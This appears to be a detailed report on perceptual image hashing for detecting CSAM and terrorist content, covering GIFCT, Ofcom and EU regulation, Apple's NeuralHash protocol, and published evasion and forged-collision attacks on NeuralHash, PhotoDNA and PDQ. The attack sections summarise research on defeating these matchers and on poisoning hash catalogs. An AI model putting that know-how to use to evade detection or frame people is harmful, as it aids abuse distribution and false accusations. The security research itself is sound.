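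Member companies add hashes of images and videos to the database and compare their own users' uploads with it. Each company applies its own rules, so a match does not oblige it to remove anything. After Christchurch, Facebook also shared web addresses where the video could be found and explained how it was enforcing its ban. GIFCT counted about 300,000 unique hashes in the database in 2020. The database began with material from groups on a United Nations sanctions list, and GIFCT widened the criteria after Christchurch because the gunman belonged to no listed group.

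Human rights organizations, including Human Rights Watch, complained to GIFCT in 2020 that outsiders could not examine the database or check what companies had put into it. They worried that it might suppress lawful speech, including footage that documents war crimes. GIFCT has replied by publishing transparency reports and commissioning an outside assessment of its effect on human rights. It also stresses that members make their own decisions about matches.

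These replies only partly answer the complaint. A transparency report can give the number of hashes in each category, but a reader cannot tell from it whether a particular hash belongs there. Members' independence is a safeguard only if they review their matches, and a small company that removes matches automatically has in effect adopted another company's judgment.

Mistakes are also harder to define for attack footage than for child abuse images, which are illegal whoever shares them. The same ten-second clip may be propaganda in one post and news in another, but its hash is identical in both. Facebook's ban on every copy of the Christchurch video was defensible in an emergency, but a company that allows news excerpts could not safely apply Facebook's hashes without review.

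### AI-generated variants of propaganda

Tech Against Terrorism, a British organization that helps technology companies deal with terrorist content, warned in 2023 that generative tools could turn one piece of propaganda into many variants and so defeat hash matching. In evidence to an Ofcom consultation that opened that November, it listed propaganda, recruitment, spreading content and circumvention among the ways terrorists could use generative AI.

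Cataloging a variant is worthwhile when, as with the Christchurch video, another 1,900 copies of it will be uploaded. If a program makes a new variant for every upload, cataloging one catches others only if they are similar enough to fall within the matching threshold. Variants with small changes to color or compression would still match, but a perceptual hash is not designed to recognize a redrawn scene.

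Tech Against Terrorism had collected more than 5,000 AI-generated items from terrorist and extremist channels when it gave its warning in 2023, but it described the activity as early experimentation. In 2024, supporters of Islamic State circulated news bulletins read by AI-generated presenters. These items were mostly new, not variants of old ones, so they are only weak evidence that extremists use AI to evade matchers.

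### Britain's decision on terrorist content

Ofcom's first code on illegal content, from December 2024, recommended hash matching only for CSAM. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed extending it to visual terrorist content, using perceptual hashes. *Ofcom's proactive technology measures* (Smith, 2025) describes the proposal and contrasts it with European Union law, which forbids governments to impose general monitoring on platforms. Smith, a lawyer, adds that British rules of this kind must be clear enough to satisfy human rights law.

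On November 16, 2026, the government laid the final version before Parliament, together with new measures on CSAM. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), a statement by the minister for online safety, says that Ofcom now recommends that relevant services use hash matching against known terrorist material. Parliament has 40 days to object, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues the amended codes. This is expected to happen in February 2027, according to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026).

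Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026) explains that adopting the measures in a code is not compulsory, but that providers who adopt them count as complying with the corresponding legal duties. The government's announcement, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026), made the measure sound compulsory by saying that "all other platforms" would have to use the technology against terrorist material.

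Small file-sharing services may find the measure hardest to follow. Baker (2026) predicted that many would have to choose between installing a matcher, blocking British visitors and ignoring Ofcom's fines, in a post on the social media server of the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organization. Tech Against Terrorism had told Ofcom that access to a database of terrorist hashes does not make it easy for a small platform to build matching into its moderation.

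Even a service with a good matcher would have had nothing to match the video against in the first hour after the Christchurch attack. In June 2026, Ofcom settled separate measures for such crises. Under these, high-risk services of any size and large services at medium risk should prepare a plan for a sudden increase in illegal content. Large services should also give the police a direct line during a crisis, which matters because it was the police who alerted Facebook in 2019.

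The November measures do not require services to detect uncataloged terrorist content. Martin reports that Ofcom was highly confident only in tools that detect CSAM images, and the regulator plans to consult in spring 2027 on extending such detection to other harms.

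## Apple's NeuralHash and scanning on the phone

Facebook ran its matchers on its own servers, where it could examine every upload. In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to move the first part of this work onto its customers' phones. Before uploading a photograph to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage, a phone would hash it and compare the hash with an encrypted catalog of known CSAM hashes stored on the phone. Apple would learn nothing about an account's photographs until about 30 of them had matched.

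Client-side scanning means checking content on a user's device before it reaches a server. Governments have since considered it for end-to-end encrypted messages, which a company's server cannot match against a catalog because only the sender and recipient can read them.

### How NeuralHash computes 96 bits

Apple's hash, NeuralHash, comes from a neural network. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) extracted the network from a Mac and described it in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*. The program resizes a picture to 360 by 360 pixels, and the network turns it into an embedding z, a list of 128 numbers. During training, the network learned to give a picture and an altered copy similar embeddings, and different pictures dissimilar ones.

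The program then compares z with 96 fixed lists of numbers, b₁ to b₉₆, and writes one bit for each:

hᵢ = 1 if bᵢ · z ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

Each bᵢ defines a plane through the embedding space, and the bit records which side of the plane the picture is on. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with z = (2, 1), b₁ = (1, −1) and b₂ = (1, −1.9). The products are 1 and 0.1, so the bits are 11. If an edit moves the embedding to (1.8, 1.1), the products become 0.7 and −0.29, and the bits become 10. The second bit flips because the embedding was close to the plane defined by b₂.

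If the planes point in random directions, the chance that a given plane separates two embeddings is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. An edit that turns the embedding by one degree therefore has a (179/180)⁹⁶, or about 59%, chance of leaving all 96 bits unchanged. A matcher that requires identical hashes will miss many copies even if the edit barely changes the embedding.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found many such misses in a collection of celebrity photographs. At least 4,629 of the pictures were duplicates or near-duplicates of others, and about 65% of these did not produce a matching hash. The researchers counted only identical hashes as matches. They say Apple's documents also provide for near matches, which would reduce the misses but increase false matches.

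### How the protocol hides each comparison

Apple (2021) explained the rest of the design in a security review. It published the review on August 13, a week after the announcement, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021).

For each photograph, the phone would create an encrypted "safety voucher" containing the result of the comparison and a low-resolution copy of the picture. The phone could not read the result. Apple's servers could open a voucher only if its photograph matched and the account had passed the required number of matches.

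This is a form of private set intersection, which finds the items two lists share without revealing the rest. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) explains that Apple's version reveals the shared items only when there are enough of them.

Apple's design enforces this rule with a cryptographic method called secret sharing. If the rule required two matches, the phone could hide a key as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and put one point from the line in each voucher. Two points determine the line and therefore the key, but one point reveals nothing about the key, because lines through it cross the axis at every height. For 30 matches, the phone would use a curve that takes 30 points to determine. It would also send some dummy vouchers, so that Apple could not count the matches in accounts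 below the limit.

Once an account passed the limit, Apple's servers would check the low-resolution copies with a second, independent hash. Human reviewers would then look at the copies. If the reviewers confirmed CSAM, Apple would disable the account and report it to NCMEC.

### Why Apple required 30 matches

Apple compared 100 million photographs that were not CSAM with hashes from NCMEC's collection and found three false matches. For its calculations, it assumed a higher rate of one in a million. Apple described this as a safety margin of two orders of magnitude, although the assumed rate is about 33 times the measured one.

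If a library contains N photographs and each falsely matches with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least k false matches is approximately

P ≈ (Np)ᵏ / k!

when Np is small. The table applies this to a library of 10,000 photographs at Apple's assumed rate, so Np = 0.01. The last column imagines a billion such accounts.

| Matches required | Chance of wrongly flagging an account | Accounts wrongly flagged |
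|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 20,000 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 6 million | About 170 |
| 5 | 1 in 1.2 trillion | Almost certainly none |
| 30 | Less than 10⁻⁹² | None |

Apple wanted the chance of wrongly flagging any given account to be below one in a trillion. A limit of five matches would meet that goal here. Apple expected to start at 30 because it assumed that every library was larger than the largest one it stored. At the same error rate, a limit of 30 would meet the goal even for a library of five million photographs.

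The weak point is the assumption that false matches are independent. A parent may take 40 nearly identical pictures of a child in a minute, and if one of them falsely matches, others probably will too. Open Privacy, a Canadian research group, also objected that nobody outside Apple knew what the test photographs showed and that NeuralHash might not treat every kind of image alike.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later found that it does not. They found no two different pictures with the same NeuralHash among their photographs without people, but found 12 such pairs among 202,599 celebrity photographs. If the 96 bits behaved like coin tosses, the first pair would have appeared after about 280 trillion pictures, but it appeared after about 70,000.

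Apple's error rate depends on the catalog, so these results do not give it directly. But about one pair in 1.7 billion collided, and at that rate a portrait compared with 1,700 similar portraits would have about a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. A real catalog is probably more varied than a collection of celebrity portraits. Apple reproduced the results and told the researchers that it was looking for solutions.

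Requiring many matches would still help if the error rate were much worse than Apple assumed. At one false match per thousand photographs, a library of 10,000 would contain ten false matches on average. If false matches were independent, the chance of reaching 30 would be about one in 4 million. That is far higher than Apple's goal, but much lower than the chance of a false flag if a single match were enough.

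### Forged matches

The calculation fails when someone forges the matches. A forger can check that each altered picture has the desired hash before sending it. If 30 such pictures reach a victim's library and their target hashes are in the catalog, the account has 30 matches, however rare accidental matches are.

A forger would have to get the pictures into the victim's iCloud Photos, and could not simply copy hashes from Apple's catalog because Apple kept it encrypted. But Struppek and colleagues point out that a criminal who already had abuse images could compute their hashes and expect some of those hashes to be in the catalog.

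Within weeks of the announcement, outsiders extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and published forged collisions. Apple responded by pointing to the second hash on its servers, which its August review had described as a protection against this attack. A forger could not study that hash, so a picture altered to fool NeuralHash would probably not match on the second check. If it did match, a reviewer would see a harmless picture.

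This is a good answer to the fear that forged pictures would lead to false reports. Struppek and colleagues object that a second hash on the server requires the company to be able to decrypt users' images. But in Apple's design, the servers could access only low-resolution copies of matched pictures, and only after an account had passed the limit. Neither safeguard helps against evasion, which is the greater weakness.

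Apple dropped the plan in December 2022 (Tsai, *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, 2025). NeuralHash remains on Apple devices for a purpose Apple has not disclosed, according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel. They found what appears to be a new version on Macs from early 2024, with similar false-match rates.

### How often attacks and plain edits changed the hash

Struppek and colleagues tested forged collisions on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet. Their mock catalog contained the hashes of 20,580 pictures of dogs. They managed to give 90.81% of the photographs the same hash as a dog picture. Most of the altered photographs had patches of color, which were sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice.

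The researchers always aimed for the catalog hash closest to the photograph's own, which is easier than matching one chosen in advance. An attacker who only wants to trigger an alarm can also pick the closest hash, but only from the catalog hashes the attacker knows.

Evasion was even easier. When the researchers could alter any part of a photograph, they changed the hashes of all 10,000 with barely visible edits. When they altered as few pixels as possible, an average of 21.5 of the 129,600 in each photograph, they still changed the hashes of 98.21%.

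Those rates count an attack as successful once a single bit changes, which defeats only a matcher that requires identical hashes. The researchers also tried to change more than half of the bits and again succeeded with every photograph, so accepting near matches would not have stopped this attack. The altered pictures still looked much like the originals.

They also applied plain edits to almost 1.3 million photographs, using nothing that an ordinary image editor cannot do.

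| Edit | Average share of bits changed | Bits out of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Compression at reasonable quality | About 2% | 2 |
| Rotation by one degree | Just over 5% | 5 |
| Doubled brightness | 22% | 21 |
| Mirroring from left to right | 29% | 28 |
| Doubled contrast | 37% | 36 |
| Mirroring from top to bottom | 37% | 36 |

Mirroring a picture changes a somewhat smaller share of the bits in NeuralHash than in PDQ, where about half flip. A matcher would still have to accept a difference of 28 bits to catch a typical mirrored copy, and would then flag many unrelated pictures.

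NeuralHash also leaks a little information about the picture. Given only the hash, a classifier the researchers trained picked the right one of 1,000 categories 4.34% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. A single prediction is usually wrong, but the hashes of a whole library could reveal what kinds of pictures its owner keeps. Apple's protocol would have protected users from this, since Apple's servers would have learned nothing about photographs that did not match.

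### Why a learned hash on a phone is exposed

A neural network is differentiable, so calculus can show how a slight change to any pixel would affect the output. This makes very faint changes effective. A color picture of 360 by 360 pixels consists of 388,800 numbers. Suppose the value behind one bit of the hash depends equally strongly on each number, and somebody changes them all by the same tiny amount. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel out, and the total is typically √388,800, or about 624, times the effect of a single change. If every change pushes the value the same way, the total is 388,800 times that effect, or about 624 times what random noise of the same size typically produces.

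Finding the right directions requires access to the network or a good approximation of it. An attacker can copy a network from a phone, unlike one that stays on a company's server, and test altered pictures in private as often as necessary. Apple's protocol hid the result of each comparison, but an attacker trying to evade a match only needs to see that the altered picture's hash is far from the original's.

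Apple could not have solved this by keeping the network secret, because its assurance that phones would search only for CSAM relied on security researchers being able to inspect the code. Replacing the network would not have helped for long either, because each new version would also have to be on the phone. Struppek and colleagues expect that training a network on attacked pictures would make it harder to fool, but doubt that it would ever be entirely secure. Later work on hardened hashes has pursued this approach.

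Having no neural network is only a partial defense, since researchers have also attacked PhotoDNA and PDQ.

### The dispute over scanning before encryption

Supporters of client-side scanning argue that it is the only way to find CSAM sent through end-to-end encrypted services. The IWF's *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse Imagery in E2EE Environments* argues for checking images at upload, which the charity considers key to stopping the spread of CSAM and protecting privacy. In November 2025, the IWF wrote that the technology for matching known images works, is already in use and preserves privacy, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community.

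The privacy argument is strongest for a matcher that blocks a known image and reports nothing. The service would not need to read anyone's messages. A false match would block one upload without triggering a police report, so forged collisions would be of little use for framing people. But users would see which images the phone blocked, so they could keep editing one until it went through. Apple's design hid matches from users, which was possible only because the phone reported to Apple instead of blocking images itself.

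*Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by Abelson and 13 other security researchers, argues against scanning on devices. According to the summary in *Investigating the Risks of Client-Side Scanning for the Use Case NeuralHash*, by Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, its central argument is that a system built to find clearly illegal content would come under great pressure to look for other things, and that people would have little chance of resisting. *Bugs in Our Pockets* also compares such scanning to bulk interception of communications, spread across everyone's devices.

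Apple had tried to prevent this kind of expansion. Its catalog would include a hash only if child-safety organizations under at least two governments had supplied it independently. Every phone would receive the same catalog, and outside auditors could check how Apple had compiled it. Apple's reviewers would check whether a picture was CSAM before reporting it, so adding a political image to the catalog would not by itself lead to a report. Apple also promised to refuse government requests to add other material.

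These were serious protections against secret misuse, but they offered less protection against a law that openly required a wider catalog and different instructions for reviewers. The same protocol would work with any list of images. Whether client-side scanning is acceptable therefore depends largely on how much people trust future governments and companies not to change its purpose, and a more accurate hash would not change that.

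### The law in late 2026

On November 16, 2026, Ofcom said in response to campaigners who wanted phones to scan for CSAM that it "does not have powers under the Act to regulate devices". Martin reports that this statement does not rule out client-side scanning in Britain. Under section 121 of the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can order a company to use accredited software to find CSAM, including in private messages. The software must first meet government accuracy standards, which came into force in September. Ofcom has not announced any accredited tool. If accuracy tests used only ordinary pictures and no deliberate attacks, they would poorly predict how such a tool performs on phones.

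For now, Ofcom's guidance on encrypted services relies on what a platform can see without reading messages. A platform may judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms backed by a British police report.

An interim regulation that the European Union adopted in July 2026 allows services to scan messages voluntarily until April 3, 2028, but expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. The EU is still negotiating a permanent law, which critics call Chat Control. The European Commission's original 2022 proposal for that law covered encrypted messages too, but by June 2026 the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave them out.

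A leak on December 1 put that agreement in doubt. Ireland, which chairs the Council of EU governments, had proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning (Reuter, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, 2026). Because these rules cover voluntary scanning, the change would allow companies to scan on devices but not require them to.

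The European Parliament wants any scanning to target particular users and to require a judge's permission, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). Breyer, who campaigns against the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) that almost 600 security and privacy scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. The negotiators plan to finish on December 8, but Reuter considers it far from certain that they will. If they don't, the interim regulation, which excludes encrypted messages, will stay in force until 2028.

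## Attacks on PhotoDNA and PDQ, 2022 to 2026

PhotoDNA and PDQ contain no neural network, but researchers have defeated both by altering cataloged pictures to avoid a match and harmless pictures to produce a false one. Between 2023 and 2026, the time needed to forge a PhotoDNA match fell from hours to minutes or seconds. One group disputes how much such attacks matter in practice, because most of them let the attacker query the hash almost without limit and damage the picture.

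### Why a tolerant hash can be steered

Jain and colleagues point out that perceptual hashes are vulnerable because they change gradually. A small change to the picture changes the hash slightly, and the attacker can see whether it moved in the right direction. With a cryptographic hash, the attacker can't measure progress this way, because any change to the file produces an unrelated hash.

An attacker also has many pictures to choose from, because very different pictures can share a hash. PhotoDNA reduces a picture to 26 × 26 = 676 brightness values and computes 144 numbers from them. If those numbers vary in proportion to the brightness values, holding all 144 fixed imposes only 144 conditions on the 676 values, which leaves at least 532 independent ways to change the picture without changing the hash. PDQ similarly reduces 4,096 brightness values to 256 bits.

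There is a limit to how faint an evasive change can be. Jain and colleagues proved this for the wave-pattern step that PDQ shares with its predecessor, pHash. Let δ be the change to the shrunken picture and ‖δ‖ its size, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The weights of the wave patterns move by at most ‖δ‖, so moving them by a distance T requires

‖δ‖ ≥ T, or a typical change of at least T/√n per pixel,

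where n is the number of pixels. In a version of pHash that keeps the weights instead of turning them into bits, the loosest threshold they tested was 1.6 and the shrunken picture had 1,024 pixels. The minimum was therefore 1.6/32 = 0.05, or 5% of the range from black to white. Doubling the threshold would double the damage an attacker has to do.

An attack on this step that used only the hash's outputs changed 96% of pictures by no more than twice the theoretical minimum. Knowing the hash's design could therefore have at most halved the change to those pictures.

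### Evasion of PDQ

Jain and colleagues' 2022 study covered PDQ and four simpler hashes, but not PhotoDNA. Their attacker had the cataloged picture, could read the hash of any altered version, and knew the matching threshold. They removed pictures with faces, then attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs in each of ten rounds. Every attack on PDQ succeeded, even when the hash had to change by more than 90 of its 256 bits.

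PDQ required the most visible changes of the five hashes. At the 90-bit threshold, 73.3% of the pictures needed a typical per-pixel change of no more than 10% of the brightness range. The researchers call such changes imperceptible, which seems generous because a 10% change is equivalent to shifting every pixel by about 25 of 255 brightness levels.

Adding altered pictures to the catalog would not have stopped the attack. The researchers made 50 variants of each of 100 pictures, and the hashes of a picture's variants typically differed from one another by about the matching threshold, so cataloging one variant would often not have caught another. This was less of a problem after the Christchurch attack, because people kept copying the same versions.

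An altered picture can also match some other catalog entry by accident. With 500,000 entries and a threshold of 90 bits, this happened to 23.3% of the altered pictures. But no service could use that threshold, because it would flag far too many innocent pictures.

Requiring several matches before flagging an account, as Apple planned, did not help much either. In a simple model, a user who sent 1,000 harmless pictures was about as likely to reach any given number of matches as a user who sent 900 harmless pictures and 100 altered illegal ones.

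### Forged matches

In 2023, Prokos, Fendley and colleagues attacked both PhotoDNA and PDQ in *Squint Hard Enough*. They mainly aimed to alter a harmless picture until it matched a chosen hash. The attacker had that hash and could compute the hashes of other pictures without knowing how the hash function worked.

They tested 30 pairs of ImageNet photographs. To choose thresholds, they compared 157 different photographs with one another and picked values at which none matched. The threshold for PDQ was 90 differing bits. For PhotoDNA, it was 1,800, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between the two hashes' 144 numbers.

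All 30 forgeries succeeded against PDQ. For PhotoDNA, 17 of the 30 attempts (57%) reached the limit according to the paper's text, but its results table lists success rates of 83% to 90% for different versions of the attack. Each PhotoDNA attack took about four hours, while the PDQ attacks took about three hours in total for all 30 pairs.

The forged PhotoDNA matches looked better. One picture came much closer to its target than the limit required but was only slightly degraded. With PDQ, the researchers could eventually match any target hash exactly, but the pictures became very noisy.

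They also tested evasion of PhotoDNA by an attacker who could learn only whether a picture matched. Each picture took less than an hour. Their example, a photograph of a boat, remained clear at more than twice the matching limit, but they did not give a success rate.

### The case that the hashes are robust

Madden and colleagues argued in 2024 that earlier studies had given attackers too much freedom, since an attack without limits on queries or distortion may always succeed. They tested attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs by an attacker with no inside knowledge. The attacker could query the hash at most 5,000 times per photograph and had to keep the typical change per pixel below 10% of the brightness range.

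They counted evasion as successful only if at least 30% of the hash bits changed (77 bits for PDQ). Their best attack achieved this for 1% of the pictures. Forging was harder, and none of their attempts brought a picture's hash within 10% of the bits of a chosen hash, for either PDQ or PhotoDNA.

Their explanation is that perceptual hashes change less smoothly than the simple account suggests. A very small change to a picture may flip no bits of the hash, and a slightly larger one may flip several more or less at random. An attacker who estimates the best direction from these responses therefore gets a noisy result. Smaller test changes make it noisier, because the attacker divides the response by the size of the change, which magnifies the noise.

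The paper's results for PhotoDNA do not fit its claim that all the hashes are robust. Under the same limits, the best attack changed at least 30% of PhotoDNA's bits for 92% of the pictures. The paper's appendix calls PDQ and NeuralHash robust but leaves out PhotoDNA.

The 92% is also hard to translate into a real evasion rate, because PhotoDNA's matchers compare hashes as numbers rather than bit by bit. Going from 127 to 128 flips all eight bits of a byte but changes its value by only one, so a hash can change in many bits and still be close to the original.

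Madden and colleagues propose randomly flipping a share of each hash's bits as a defense. Flipping 10% reduced the success rate of the best attack on PhotoDNA from 92% to 27%. But 10% of PDQ's bits is about 26, and the usual threshold allows a difference of only 31, which would leave little room for ordinary edits.

### Faster attacks in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested evasion on 50 ImageNet photographs and forging on 50 pairs. Their attacker could compute hashes and knew or could estimate the threshold. All the attacks on PhotoDNA and PDQ succeeded. They argue that earlier attacks were slow because they changed pictures one pixel at a time, while PhotoDNA and PDQ respond to larger areas.

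At the 2023 study's limit of 1,800, forging a PhotoDNA match took half an hour on an ordinary computer processor, while the earlier attack took four hours on a graphics card. However, the faster attack changed the picture more than twice as much in total. Forging a PDQ match took about four minutes. A slower version took 45 minutes and reduced the visible difference by about 30%, according to a standard measure of how different two pictures look to people.

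By July 2026, researchers had also automated the design of attacks, using a program that evolves other programs. This method did not require information about how the hashes worked. Compared with the strongest attack it started from, its best results raised a combined attack score by 38.3% for PDQ and 8.1% for PhotoDNA. These percentages do not measure the share of pictures on which the attacks succeeded.

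The largest change for PhotoDNA came in March 2026, when Deryck and colleagues used their reconstruction of its algorithm to design attacks. They found that the hash function is piecewise linear, so within certain limits each number in the hash changes in exact proportion to changes in pixel brightness. An attacker who knows the proportions can calculate the pixel changes needed instead of estimating them from many trials.

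With this knowledge, they made pairs of different pictures with identical PhotoDNA hashes, altered chosen pictures to match a given hash exactly, and made pictures that looked the same as the originals but had distant hashes. The attacks had success rates at or near 100% and took seconds or minutes on a personal laptop. They worked on both the reconstructed function and PhotoDNA itself. The researchers could also recover rough shapes from a picture's hash.

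Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks affect the version of PhotoDNA now in use, according to the technology news site CyberInsider. The researchers had told the company in advance and withheld some details for safety. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel say that PhotoDNA is continually updated, in part to reduce false positives. Prokos and colleagues disclosed their findings to both Microsoft and Facebook, but their paper records no reply from either. Facebook had already warned in PDQ's specification that the hash was not designed to resist deliberate attacks.

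### Which assumptions separate the results

| Study | Attack | What the attacker could learn | Success | Cost per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Evasion of PDQ | The hash of any picture | 100% | A few hundred rounds of changes for most pictures |
| Prokos and colleagues | Forged PhotoDNA matches | The hash of any picture | 57%, or 83% to 90% | About 4 hours |
| Prokos and colleagues | Forged PDQ matches | The hash of any picture | 100% | About 6 minutes |
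| Madden and colleagues | Evasion of PDQ | Up to 5,000 hashes | At most 1% | Limited by the number of queries |
| Madden and colleagues | Evasion of PhotoDNA | Up to 5,000 hashes | Up to 92% | Limited by the number of queries |
| Zhang and colleagues | Forged PhotoDNA matches | The hash of any picture | 100% | Half an hour |
| Zhang and colleagues | Forged PDQ matches | The hash of any picture | 100% | About 4 minutes |
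| Deryck and colleagues | Evasion and forged matches, PhotoDNA | The full design | Close to 100% | Seconds or minutes |

Much of the disagreement comes from the thresholds. A loose threshold makes evasion harder, because the hash has to move further from the original, but it makes forging easier, because the hash does not have to come as close to the target.

Jain's and Zhang's groups showed that attackers could evade PDQ at thresholds of around 90 bits, so evasion at the usual 31 bits should be easier. The forged PDQ matches are weaker. In one of Prokos and colleagues' examples, the harmless picture started 112 bits from its target and ended 88 bits away, which is still too far to match at a 31-bit threshold.

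The same problem affects Zhang and colleagues' main test of forged PhotoDNA matches, which used a limit of 3,855 instead of 1,800. If two hashes differ by d₁ to d₁₄₄, their Euclidean distance satisfies

√(d₁² + … + d₁₄₄²) ≥ (|d₁| + … + |d₁₄₄|) / 12.

Their forged pictures were just below the limit, at about 3,851 on average. That means an average Euclidean distance of at least 321, well above the recommended thresholds of 150 to 175 that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite. Deryck and colleagues' exact matches avoid this problem because a distance of zero counts as a match at any threshold.

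Madden and colleagues set a demanding standard for both attacks. For evasion, they required the altered picture's hash to look like that of a different picture, but an attacker only has to cross the matching threshold. Their best attacks changed at least 10% of PDQ's bits for 64% of the pictures and at least 20% of the bits for 10% of the pictures. The usual threshold is 31 bits, or about 12%, so even an attacker limited to 5,000 queries could have evaded PDQ with between 10% and 64% of the pictures.

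Their reason for the stricter standard was that an altered picture might otherwise match another entry in the catalog. But Jain's and Zhang's groups both tested for this and found that it rarely happened at realistic thresholds.

The limit of 5,000 queries is also hard to justify for these two hashes. PDQ has been open source since 2019, and copies of PhotoDNA have leaked, so an attacker can run either one on their own computer, where each query takes little computing time and alerts nobody. The limit makes sense when a hash is secret and an attacker can reach it only through a company's server.

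More queries also reduce the noise that Madden and colleagues describe. They calculate that Jain and colleagues' attack allowed up to 8 million queries per picture, 1,600 times as many as Madden and colleagues allowed. If the errors are independent, averaging over 1,600 times as many trials reduces the noise by a factor of 40, the square root of 1,600. Most of Jain and colleagues' pictures needed far fewer than 8 million queries, however.

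The limit on visible damage is more reasonable, since a ruined picture is of little use to someone who wants to share it. This limit still matters for forged pictures. Madden and colleagues, who set it at 10% of the brightness range, estimate that the 2023 forgeries changed a typical pixel by 19% for PhotoDNA and 42% for PDQ.

The later work shows that an attacker with the published description of PhotoDNA can both evade it and forge matches, quickly and without ruining the picture. PDQ can also be evaded, even by simply rotating the picture. But none of these studies produced a clean-looking picture that matches a chosen PDQ hash at the usual threshold. Madden and colleagues' conclusion may still be right for that case, although they did not test an attacker who knew PDQ's public design.

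Deryck and colleagues conclude that PhotoDNA is unreliable for detecting illegal content. The conclusion is fair for people willing to use an attack, but it goes too far for those who re-share old pictures without trying to evade detection, because PhotoDNA still matches those copies.

### What each attacker needs

An evader needs the cataloged picture, which a person who wants to share it already has, but does not need access to the catalog. The evader can run the hash privately to check that the altered version's hash is far from the original's, although a small risk remains that the altered version will match another entry.

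A forger needs a hash that is in the catalog. The organizations that compile catalogs impose legal agreements to keep the hashes secret, but a criminal could obtain some by hashing known abuse images, as with NeuralHash. An insider could also leak the catalog, and a system that stored it unencrypted on phones would expose it to anyone able to extract it.

Prokos and colleagues describe how someone could instead get a doctored picture into the catalog. The attacker alters an illegal picture so that its hash matches that of a harmless one, such as a political meme, and arranges for a child-protection organization to find the altered picture. The matcher then flags anyone who sends the unaltered meme. Checking new entries by hand would not prevent this, because the cataloged picture really is illegal.

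### False accusations and floods of alarms

Clearing the victim of a forged match does not undo the harm. Prokos and colleagues note that companies often keep a reported user's account closed even after police find that the report was mistaken. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel add that people can lose access to personal data during a long appeal and that their reputations can suffer.

Human review remains the main protection against forged matches, because a reviewer can dismiss one before anyone reports the user. Repeated false matches with the same entry would also give the catalog's keeper a reason to check that entry. A service that acts on matches without review loses both protections.

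Review works less well for encrypted messages, because even if the reviewer dismisses the alert, they have seen a picture that only the sender and recipient should have seen. An attacker inside the company could also use an alert to learn who was sharing a particular political image. Prokos and colleagues cite the 2019 American case against former Twitter employees accused of spying on critics of the Saudi government.

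Faster attacks also make it easier to overwhelm reviewers. If a laptop forged one picture a minute, it would produce 1,440 a day, which would take 12 hours to review at 30 seconds per alert. At four hours per forgery, the speed of the 2023 PhotoDNA attacks, it would produce six a day, which would take three minutes to review. The forger would still have to upload the pictures, so limits on new accounts would help.

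Requiring both PhotoDNA and PDQ to match can reduce the number of forged alerts that reach reviewers, because a forger has to fool both hashes with the same picture. But an evader then has to defeat only one of them. If a service accepts either match, an evader has to defeat both, but a forger can choose the easier target, and the service gets accidental false matches from both hashes.

A service could hold an upload for review if either hash matches, but report it to the authorities only if both match and a reviewer confirms. Zhang and colleagues, who attacked one hash at a time, also suggest combining different kinds of hash and choosing some of the compared features at random and in secret. Secrecy would matter because attackers can already run both PhotoDNA and PDQ, and could test a picture against the two together.

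## CertPHash and DualShield: image hashes built to resist evasion

Researchers have tried to protect image hashes from evasion by training them on attacked pictures and, more recently, by proving that no change below a certain size can break a match.

Training a hash on attacked pictures gives no assurance that it will resist attacks unlike those in its training. Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, trained DINOHash, a neural hash for recognizing AI-generated images, this way. They wrote that evasion and forgery would be extremely difficult even for an attacker with full access to the network. In 2026, Sun and colleagues attacked DINOHash with the same access and evaded it with every picture. Their smallest attacks changed a typical color value by about 12 of 255 levels, while Singhi and colleagues had described attacks as typically staying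 below 8.

A proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. If q is a copy that matches the cataloged picture r, the proof shows that M(r, q + δ) = 1, meaning the altered copy still matches, for every change δ smaller than a limit R. Researchers call this certified robustness, and it does not cover changes larger than R.

### How CertPHash works

In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) presented the first perceptual hash with such proofs. They trained neural networks to reproduce PhotoDNA or PDQ hashes while limiting how much a small change to the picture could alter the output.

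Verification software checks a network by tracking a whole range of inputs through its layers. Yang and colleagues give a toy example with one input and three layers, which multiply by 2, 3 and 4. Between layers, the network replaces negative numbers with zero. For inputs from −1 to 2, the first layer gives −2 to 4, which becomes 0 to 4. The second gives 0 to 12 and the third 0 to 48, so no input in the range can produce an output above 48. For a hash, the software computes a range for every number in the output. If even the farthest output in those ranges is within the matching threshold of the original hash, no change of the permitted size can evade the matcher.

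These ranges are often much wider than the outputs a network produces, so the check can fail even when no attack exists. CertPHash's training therefore penalizes the worst output in the range, not just the output for one attacked picture. A second penalty applies when the hashes of two different pictures could be too close, and a third keeps the ranges stable during training.

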